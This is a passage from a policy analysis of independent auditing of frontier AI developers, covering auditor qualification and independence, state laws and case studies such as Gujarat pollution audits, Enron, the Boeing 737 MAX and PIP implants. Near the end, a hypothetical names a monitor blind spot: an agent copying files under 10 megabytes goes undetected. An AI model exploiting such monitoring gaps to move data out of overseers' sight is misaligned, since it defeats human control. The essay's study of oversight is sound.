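The Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2025 that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs to mirror the development team role for role, because auditors cannot audit a role they don't have themselves. Probably none of these organisations could meet that standard. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working on the November assessment.

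Chiodo's rule seems too strict for most audits, since an auditor can sample a company's work without matching its payroll. But it is right about specialists, because a team with no biologist cannot judge a test for biological weapons risk, even if it understands language models well.

Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. They propose a basic qualification for auditors, with further endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Experts without the qualification could still do narrow technical jobs. They also want to train academics and graduate students as auditors, because universities have many people with the right technical skills. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on how qualified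 and independent evaluators should be.

The cost is small for the companies under audit. Even for the smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, a $1 million audit would take about 0.06% of a year's revenue. The trouble is what the money does to the auditor. Accountants often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited all five of the largest developers, and charged each the same, would get 20% of its fees from each:

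1 ÷ 5 = 20%.

An audit firm would need at least seven equal clients to get less than 15% of its revenue from each, and there may not be seven AI companies of similar size. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit might have to be higher for AI, or that audit firms might need other kinds of clients. A second difficulty is that many of the best-qualified people own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the company under audit, but would let other team members keep working on the audit if they disclose theirs.

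In September 2026, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about how AI companies should treat outside evaluators. The letter would exclude any evaluator that a frontier company owns, governs or does other significant business with. That could rule out a large consultancy such as Accenture, depending on how much other business it does with the developer. The signatories also want each company to bring in several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagree.

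Rules about fees and shares don't stop auditors from losing their independence by befriending a company's staff. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because even a million documents are useless with nobody to explain them. But he also worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Both points are right, so the access auditors need can also make them less independent.

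Small evaluators have the least protection against financial pressure. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls their funding "brittle and unsustainable" because many could easily come to depend on the companies they evaluate. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

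### Access, and someone to check the auditors

Secure access must prevent auditors from leaking the model and developers from watching the tests and training their next model to pass them. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined have tried running evaluations inside secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer chip where neither side can see the other's secrets, but so far only with small systems that the public does not use. The usual alternative is for auditors to work on the developer's premises and devices, which protects the developer's secrets better than the auditor's.

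The authority would also have to check audits after issuing licences. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second team repeat an audit with the same access as the first. This would test quality well, but it would be expensive because the developer would have to provide access twice. The people checking the audits would also need to know as much as the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose that an "auditor of auditors" employ them, and that it be a nonprofit partly so that it could pay more than the government does, but nobody has set one up for frontier AI.

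### What California and Virginia have enacted

Governor Newsom signed two California bills on auditors on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. One, SB 813, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a California State Senate press release describes its framework as voluntary. The bill's text (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, what an organisation must show to become an independent verification organisation (IVO). The agency must consider applicants' technical expertise, how they choose their tests and how they handle conflicts of interest. The company being assessed may pay the IVO at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result.

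The law does not contain the criteria. The agency must set up working groups to help identify standards, and they must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the systems best, but they will also be helping to decide who may inspect their employers. The law sets no deadline for the agency to approve its first IVO.

California will certify auditors but will not require any developer to hire one. Illinois will require audits without certifying the auditors.

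Earlier versions of SB 813 went much further. In one, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer whose certified model hurt someone could have used the certificate as a defence in court. Legislators weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and later removed it. Under the final law, an audit that followed the standards is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. Another version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced standards for audits, but legislators dropped that too. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, which developed the IVO model, as the bill's source.

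The other California law, AB 1405, requires the same agency to open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that day, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 uses that term for an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Research like METR's study of Anthropic's progress probably falls outside this definition, so METR could continue it without registering.

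A registered auditor pays an annual fee, gives the agency information for publication, and puts its registration number on its advertising. It must not accept an audit if a financial or other interest would impair its objectivity. Its staff must not seek a job with the company being audited during the audit, although an earlier draft would have made them wait until 12 months after it ended. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register, and refer the case to the attorney general.

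A registration number would show that the auditor exists, has accepted certain rules and remains on the register. That is useful, especially to a worried employee who wants to know where to complain. It would not show that the auditor can tell a good test for biological weapons risk from a bad one, because the legislature's summary of the law doesn't mention any examination of auditors' skill. The law also conditionally exempts licensed accountants from some of the reporting and independence requirements because a state board already regulates them, but that board can vouch only for their accounting.

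Virginia has only commissioned a study. Its governor approved HB 797 on 8 April 2026 and it took effect on 1 July, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). As introduced, the bill would have had the state's information technology agency license independent verification organisations with help from a new advisory board, according to LegiList's *HB 797* (2026). The enacted version, published in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), requires a legislative commission to evaluate whether such a framework is feasible and what it would do. The Transparency Coalition, which advised legislators on the Illinois and California measures, expects Virginia to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

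### Why Britain decided to wait

In September 2025, the UK government decided that it was too early to certify audit methods or to rely on accrediting audit firms. It preferred to start with individual auditors, but thought that setting up a regulated professional body straight away might be premature. Before any professional certificate or register, its planned consortium would spend its first year writing a voluntary code of ethics, working out which skills auditors need and listing the information they need from companies.

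The objection to certifying methods was that experts are still working out the best ones, so a certificate might suggest a consensus that does not exist. Certification would also tend to keep a method unchanged while the technology changed. The roadmap cites an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, in which the cost kept many firms out and approval took six months to a year on average. A frontier developer might release several models in that time.

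The problem with accreditation was a shortage of standards. Britain's accreditation service was running a pilot for bodies that certify how organisations manage AI, but a well-managed company can still have a dangerous model. Some certificates in AI assurance were already on sale, but no accredited body had issued any of them, and the government could not easily tell how good they were.

Britain's AI assurance market has 524 companies and about 12,500 employees, according to the roadmap, but most of it has little to do with catastrophic risk. It includes companies that check hiring tools for bias, for example. Firms that assess other companies' systems make up only a small part of it. Companies in the market also reported trouble finding staff with the right mix of skills, and mostly trained auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive or impractical. The government promised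 £11 million for new assurance methods, with the first applications due in spring 2026. That would pay for roughly a dozen AAL-2 audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate.

### Which should come first, the duty or the auditors?

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI. The law would require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, have a federal centre evaluate models before release, and replace state laws on the same risks. Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan's main complaint is that the blueprint lists duties that can only be met in order, and that the early steps are missing. The audits and evaluations depend on test methods and certified assessors that do not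 exist yet, and the blueprint gives only single sentences to developing them, which would take several years.

Khan cites the precedent of a law Congress passed in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of which incidents count. Defining a cyber incident is surely easier than defining an acceptable risk from a frontier model, so the FRONTIER Act's allowance of 180 days for licensing rules looks very optimistic.

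Like the FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules, the blueprint could let state laws lapse before the federal system is working, as Khan points out.

The opposing view is that waiting will not produce auditors. Few people will train for a profession with a handful of possible clients, none of whom has to hire them, and few firms will pay to develop detailed standards that nobody has to meet. According to the UK roadmap, market incentives to invest in new assurance methods are weak. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* predicts that an IVO system would encourage better evaluations, though it concedes that the path to one is "still being paved". The European think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to build up a market of assessors through active oversight and a clear accreditation scheme, with grants and competitions to increase the supply.

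Aviation gives some support to the view that an authority can start with rough standards and improve them. Brundage and colleagues recount that the United States made some certification compulsory in 1926, with the backing of industry leaders who thought aeroplanes would not succeed commercially without it. The standards became much stricter decades later, but this followed serious accidents, including a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Auditing frontier AI is meant to avoid having to learn from such accidents.

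Requiring audits can also create a profession that does little to protect the public. In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) judges that the law's scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and warns that a badly designed system of assessors could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote it and used to lead work on responsible AI at Meta, thinks outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). If the law requires only a signed report, companies will look for firms that produce one cheaply. Brundage and colleagues, who favour more demand for audits, caution that asking auditors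 for the impossible encourages them to cut corners.

I think the case for a mandate is stronger for compliance audits than for adequacy assessments. Compliance audits can start now, using the developer's own framework as the standard. Requiring them would give new firms some income and experience, and would show officials which auditors are competent. Adequacy assessments judge whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, which requires criteria and tests that the field still lacks. A legal deadline will not make a doubtful test valid, so a licence for this work in 2027 would mostly certify that the applicant was sensible and independent.

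A bill in the New York State Senate would take the steps in roughly this order. It would require large developers to get an annual report from an outside verifier, and from 1 January 2029 they could use only verifiers accredited by a state office. The office would review its rules every year to reflect changes in the market, gaps in earlier verification and new research on catastrophic risk. The firms that won the first contracts would have a head start in getting accredited and would probably have considerable influence over the rules. Officials could limit this by inspecting the early audits themselves before deciding what to require.

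## What happened in other industries when companies paid their own auditors?

Public authorities certified auditors in other industries long before anyone proposed it for AI, and they usually let companies choose and pay their own auditors. Four cases show how that can turn out: pollution audits of Indian factories, American financial audits since Enron collapsed, Boeing's 737 MAX, and breast implants made by the French company PIP. In each case, the people doing the checking already had some form of official approval.

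### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator.

The rules for auditors were strict. Each four-person audit team needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and had to renew its certification every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify it for a false report. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone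 and colleagues, 2013) infers that auditors often skipped measurements and made up the readings.

Working with the regulator, they took all 473 plants in two regions that had to have these audits, and randomly moved about half to a new system for 2009 and 2010. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not dismiss it.
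- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

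Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and other airborne particles. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29 of every 100 auditor readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this to about 5, a fall of roughly 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at plants under the new system. They had the same certificate and presumably the same skills at both sets of plants, so incompetence can't explain the false reports.

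The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants and from water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, and the average effect shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues think the worst polluters responded because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it used those penalties on about a tenth of the plants, which had their water or electricity cut off.

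The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The bonuses may have mattered, because reported pollution in the new system jumped just as they began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A flat fee does little good if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient even if someone occasionally repeats the measurements.

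Research on other markets supports the same conclusion. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of ratings given to the same companies by two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. In a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, higher wages reduced corruption only when there was a reasonable chance of an audit.

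### American accountants after Enron

Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, employed state-licensed accountants. In 2000, Enron paid the firm $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which let companies keep choosing and paying their auditors. The act gave the choice to a committee of independent directors and banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not.

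The biggest change was the creation of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the auditors of listed companies and can fine them or bar them from auditing those companies. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. By law, it must publish a report on each inspection.

Inspectors review a sample of a firm's audits. The most serious common finding is that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, which doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong. At the Big Four, the four largest firms, inspectors found such deficiencies in 26% of the audits they reviewed in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The 2025 figures ranged from 5% at Deloitte and Ernst & Young to 13% at KPMG (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB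 Audit Inspection Results*).

Two decades after registration began, inspectors were still finding faults in about a quarter of the audits they selected at the most prestigious firms. Auditors of brokerage firms, who must register with the same board, do much worse. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025. Registration is therefore a weak indicator of the quality of a particular audit.

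The drop to 8% is hard to interpret. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, treats it as meaningful progress in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, casts doubt on the improvement. If earlier trends had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%, and the post puts the odds of such a large fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years.

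In the meantime, the SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. The House of Representatives voted to abolish the board in 2025, but the Senate took that provision out of the bill. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the board brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and that its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million.

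The CLS post calls its suspicion of a softer regulator speculative, because the law keeps most of the inspection process secret. The firms may have improved a great deal, but the public now has trouble telling whether auditors got better or inspectors became more lenient. That is a serious weakness in a system meant to help people decide whether to trust auditors.

It is also hard to tell how much the board has improved auditing overall, because Congress applied the reform to all listed companies at once, leaving no comparison group like the one in Gujarat. Internationally, a survey of audit regulators found problems in 47% of inspected audits in 2014, 26% in 2022 and 35% in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. The figures suggest gains can reverse, though regulators differ in how they pick and judge audits.

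### Boeing's own staff and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new aircraft design before airlines can use it. The FAA has delegated some of this work for more than 50 years, because its staff is limited and the manufacturers' engineers know the aircraft best. Under the system it set up in 2005, certain Boeing employees act on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays them. This is closer to officially approved self-assessment than to a third-party audit, and it is the most extreme of the four cases.

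The FAA was supposed to delegate mainly low-risk, well-understood work and stay directly involved in anything new or critical. But by 2016 it had handed over 87% of the 737 MAX's certification, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

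Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known about warning signs. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes several cases:

- In 2013, one of them agreed to a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training.
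- Four knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator. Federal guidelines assume a response within four. The investigators found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.
- In 2016, one raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, but did not pass them on to the FAA.

In an internal Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded felt "undue pressure". But the committee staff also found that in some of these cases employees broke no rule by staying silent, because nothing required them to pass the information on.

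The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for certifying the 737 MAX. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software, until after the first crash. The plane had in effect passed a compliance audit, but the standards and process were not adequate for the new software.

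The government did not reliably correct Boeing either. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with the company. In 2015, Boeing paid $12 million to settle a series of earlier FAA enforcement cases, about 0.015% of the more than $80 billion in gross profit it made over the five years when most of those violations occurred.

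The FAA has since returned some of the work to Boeing. In 2019 it stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for finished 737 MAX aircraft. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks, and the FAA (2026) reports that it found comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own. Boeing has issued all of them since 20 July 2026.

The evidence from the alternating weeks is mildly encouraging about delegation, but it comes from the FAA's own account, and Boeing knew the agency was watching closely. Checking whether a finished aircraft matched a design the FAA had already approved was also fairly routine work. Delegation failed at the much harder task of judging whether a new design is safe.

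### PIP's breast implants

In Europe, private companies called notified bodies certify many medical devices before they go on sale. National governments designate these bodies, but each manufacturer chooses and pays its own. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, to audit its quality system.

PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from TÜV Rheinland's auditors, who announced their visits in advance. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before regulators pulled them from the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). Because PIP then became insolvent, many of the women sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, instead.

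One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany for €40,000, arguing that it could have discovered the fraud by looking at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2017 that a notified body's role is to protect patients. But the court found that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records unless there is evidence that something is wrong. It left national courts to decide whether a notified body is liable to patients (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

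National courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A French court held it liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015 and dismissed the claims of more than 3,000 people, as Yeo (2015) reports in *TÜV Rheinland’s legal woes over PIP will strengthen NBs sector*. France's highest civil court overturned the appeal court's ruling in 2018, and a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. In Germany, Schmitt lost her case.

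The possibility of paying damages gives a certifier only a weak reason to be careful if it takes more than a decade to find out whether it has to pay. The EU's later rules address the problem more directly by requiring notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years.

### Selection, payment, re-checking and liability

| Case | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who re-checks the work | What a bad checker risks |
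|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, rarely | Decertification, in theory |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Lower pay, and probably future work |
| US financial audits since 2002 | A committee of the company's board | The company | The PCAOB | Fines, loss of registration, lawsuits from investors |
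| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, with the FAA's permission | Boeing | The FAA | Little personally; Boeing bears most of the liability |
| PIP implants | PIP | PIP | The national authority that designated the certifier | Loss of designation; lawsuits with uncertain results |
| FRONTIER Act, largest developers | The developer, from licence holders | Probably the developer | The Under Secretary, if he or she chooses | Loss of licence; almost no lawsuits |

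Of these cases, only the Gujarat study fairly tests what happens when someone other than the company selects and pays the auditor. Boeing and PIP are famous because they ended in disaster, and people rarely write reports about the many company-paid certifications that go well. These two cases therefore show how company-paid certification can fail, but not how often. A certifier paid by the French state might also have believed PIP's lies, at least for a while.

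The cases give good reason to doubt that official approval is enough. Gujarat's auditors were certified, TÜV Rheinland was designated, and Boeing's representatives had the FAA's permission. Approval usefully kept out people without the right degrees or experience, but it did not give anyone a reason to report bad news about a client or an employer.

The table also shows that who pays an auditor and who chooses it are separate problems. Suppose five AI developers paid equal shares into a common fund, and each then chose its own auditor. No developer would pay its auditor directly, but a harsh auditor could still lose the work. If a public body assigned the auditors and each developer paid a fixed fee, a harsh auditor would keep the client and the income. So taking the choice of auditor away from the developer probably matters more than changing who pays.

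AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that AI legislation has mostly let developers hire their own auditors. It also describes a pilot that Connecticut enacted in 2026. A state department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

#### Few clients

The researchers in Gujarat could easily assign auditors at random because there were hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms. The FRONTIER Act's top tier contains roughly five developers, and there might be only two or three licensed verifiers, so assigning them at random would achieve little by itself. The verifiers would also not be interchangeable, since one might specialise in biological weapons and another in deceptive models. A developer could reasonably worry about a verifier that had just spent a year working inside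 its closest rival.

Still, assignment may be more valuable when clients are scarce. A Gujarati audit team that lost one of its 15 plants could find another, but a verifier with two AI developers as clients would lose half its income if one left, and could not find a replacement. A public body could assign verifiers for a fixed term of about three years, taking their specialities and conflicts of interest into account instead of using a lottery. A common fund would also be easy to run with so few contributors.

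#### Products that change quickly

The Gujarat colleges could check an auditor's reading ten days later because a factory does not change much in that time, but a frontier AI system might. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

The 737 MAX shows how dangerous a late change can be. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS, a flight-control system, more power over the aircraft. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. AI developers could misjudge a change in the same way, and the EU's code of practice sometimes lets them skip outside evaluation based on their own judgement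 of a change.

In one respect, though, AI is easier to re-check than a factory. Smoke disperses, but a developer can keep an exact copy of the model an auditor tested. A second team could run the same tests on that copy months later, and any difference in the results would come from the testing, not the model. This would not work for a company's habits and decisions, because the company can't keep a copy of them.

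#### No agreed measurement

Gujarat limited airborne particles to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and colleges measured them with the same equipment. A big gap between their readings was therefore good evidence that the auditor had been careless or dishonest. By contrast, two teams that disagree about whether an AI model's catastrophic risk is acceptable may both be honest and competent.

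The accuracy bonus therefore would not transfer well to adequacy assessments. An auditor paid for agreeing with a second team would try to guess that team's conclusion, and the safest guess would usually be the conventional view. An auditor who noticed something everyone else had missed would lose money by reporting it.

The bonus might work for factual questions, such as whether the developer ran a test before release, whether the tested model was the one it released, or how often a monitor caught a known kind of attack. Most of these are questions for compliance audits. In financial auditing, the PCAOB usually checks whether an auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, rather than whether the opinion was right. An inspector of AI auditors could do the same without first settling how much risk is acceptable, though someone would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

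#### Rare disasters

A polluting factory pollutes every day, and companies correct false accounts every year, so regulators in those fields get regular evidence of how good the auditors are. AI catastrophes have to be extremely rare for the technology to be tolerable at all. Suppose careless auditing raised the chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% a year. A careless auditor would then have a better than 90% chance of getting through a decade without one:

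0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904.

A careless company's record would look the same as a careful competitor's until an accident. The 737 MAX's certification looked like a success for the 17 months the plane flew passengers before its first crash.

Waiting for disasters is thus a poor way to judge AI auditors, and threatening to punish them afterwards is not much better, so officials would have to test them directly. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something at random to see whether the inspector reports it. With a developer's help, an official could hide a flaw in a copy of the developer's monitoring system, or remove a required test from a set of records, and see whether the auditor noticed. Although this would mostly measure whether auditors can find the kinds of problem that officials already know how to create, it would catch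 an auditor who hardly looked.

#### Getting bad news to the government

Some lessons depend very little on the technology. Boeing's representatives could keep quiet without breaking a rule, so a law on AI auditing should require auditors to send serious findings straight to the government. The FRONTIER Act requires this of its licensed verifiers, but not of the annual compliance auditors. In 2022, the FAA adopted a related reform that it says lets manufacturers' delegated staff speak freely with its officials at any time. Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI are more restrictive.

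PIP's frauds depended on knowing when the auditors were coming. Brundage and colleagues include unannounced visits only in AAL-4, their highest level of assurance, but these visits need no new technology, so governments could require them much sooner than AAL-4's other requirements. Assessors who already work inside a developer's offices could do something similar by requesting a random selection of records at short notice.

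A re-checker that stays strict may be the hardest thing to copy. Gujarat's new system lasted two years, and researchers ran it with outside money. The PCAOB has had a permanent staff and a legal duty to publish its findings, but it still lost much of its leadership and budget within about a year of a change of government. An office that licensed AI auditors would face pressure from a handful of very rich companies, and the FRONTIER Act gives it no money of its own. Congress could make it harder for the office to quietly become less strict by setting in law how many audits it must repeat each year and requiring it to publish how often the second team disagreed with the first.

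## Is assessment without certified auditors too light a check?

Most outside assessors of frontier AI have no official certificate and work on terms the developer has agreed to. Critics think this gives the developer too many ways to avoid bad news. It can pick a friendly assessor, keep the worst problem out of scope, withhold records and redact the report. If a damaging finding still appears in the report, the developer can reply that it met its own standard, and usually nobody can make it change anything. Each of these powers might be defensible alone, but the developer holds all of them. An honest assessor could therefore sign a favourable report that is accurate but from which the public would learn very little.

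People who want stricter assessment tend to use blunter terms than "light touch", which can also be a compliment. In May 2026 Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, urged the Trump administration to keep its "light-touch approach" to AI in general. He meant that it should avoid rules so rigid that they stifled the technology before anyone understood its benefits, and was not discussing outside assessment.

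Avani Desai runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman. In her Fortune article *Schellman CEO* (2026), she welcomed the White House accord but objected that it does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The article discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so the firm would probably gain customers if companies had to use accredited assessors. But the text of the accord does leave these points undefined.

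A coalition of 20 organisations and five individuals called for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory, independent audits in a letter to Senate leaders of 16 September 2026, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026). The signatories are as different as Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. Voluntary commitments, they write, "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wrote this 13 days before the accord, so they were referring to earlier commitments. They did not ask for certified auditors, which suggests that they worry more about who has power over developers than about assessors' qualifications.

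### Choosing the assessor and the scope

*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that New York's law leaves third-party involvement almost entirely up to developers.

The scope of an assessment is just as open. Desai imagines an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. It would be worse if the same firm had helped design the controls. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

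The best defence of letting developers choose their assessors is that good assessment depends on trust. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht thinks evaluators' working relationships with AI companies give them a large advantage over government inspectors. *Send them in* predicts that a company's Slack channel would go quiet if experts from the National Security Agency joined it. Leicht also thinks the American government lacks the expertise to do the assessments itself.

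That is a good argument for using private evaluators, but a weaker one for letting companies decide whether to admit them. Leicht concedes that familiarity can make evaluators less willing to confront their hosts, and thinks this is a much bigger problem when companies can choose whether to be evaluated. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that giving auditors desks alongside employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Leicht would keep private evaluators but have the government require companies to admit them.

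Defenders can also point out that uncertified assessors have published unwelcome findings, as METR did about Anthropic's risk report. But a consultancy hired in the last week of December to meet the White House deadline might not publish such findings.

A narrow scope can be legitimate, because six people cannot examine a whole company in a few months and may learn more by investigating one question properly. A scope fixed by law can also become outdated. If Congress had written one in 2023, it would probably have required only tests of finished models, and auditors might now have no time for the models that companies use internally. This is a reason to keep the scope flexible, but an assessor or a public official could adjust it as easily as the developer could.

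### Access and redaction

Leicht complains that when developers invited evaluators in after an incident, the evaluators got six days to investigate and then had to explain what they had not been allowed to do. The companies could reply that access has expanded considerably without any law requiring it. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, and that nobody formally expected the work to inform release decisions. By autumn 2026, METR had staff inside Anthropic, and Anthropic could not veto their report.

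Companies might also share less with an inspector who reported to a prosecutor. That matters a great deal when the evidence is ambiguous and only the developer's staff can explain it. But a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, and is most likely to do so when it has something to hide.

Redaction is harder to defend. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reserved the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from evaluators' reports, but promised not to remove findings just because they were unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that anyone who starts by reserving a right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Chiodo's objection goes too far, because a report that explained how to steal a dangerous model would make everybody less safe.

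Edwards makes a better objection, that political and commercial considerations will decide what companies redact. Suppose an evaluator writes that Anthropic's monitor never detects an AI agent copying files smaller than 10 megabytes. That sentence would be useful to an attacker and embarrassing to Anthropic. Amodei's rule would let Anthropic remove it for security reasons, whatever the real motive. An official who could read the full report could at least ask why the sentence was removed.

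### Standards that developers write themselves

According to a 2026 opinion article in Fortune, "the same organizations building the models are also deciding what counts as passing", and nobody outside can reliably distinguish a company with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. The article contrasts this with Boeing, which would not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly. Boeing is an awkward example because the government had left much of the 737 MAX's certification to the company, but the complaint about AI is fair.

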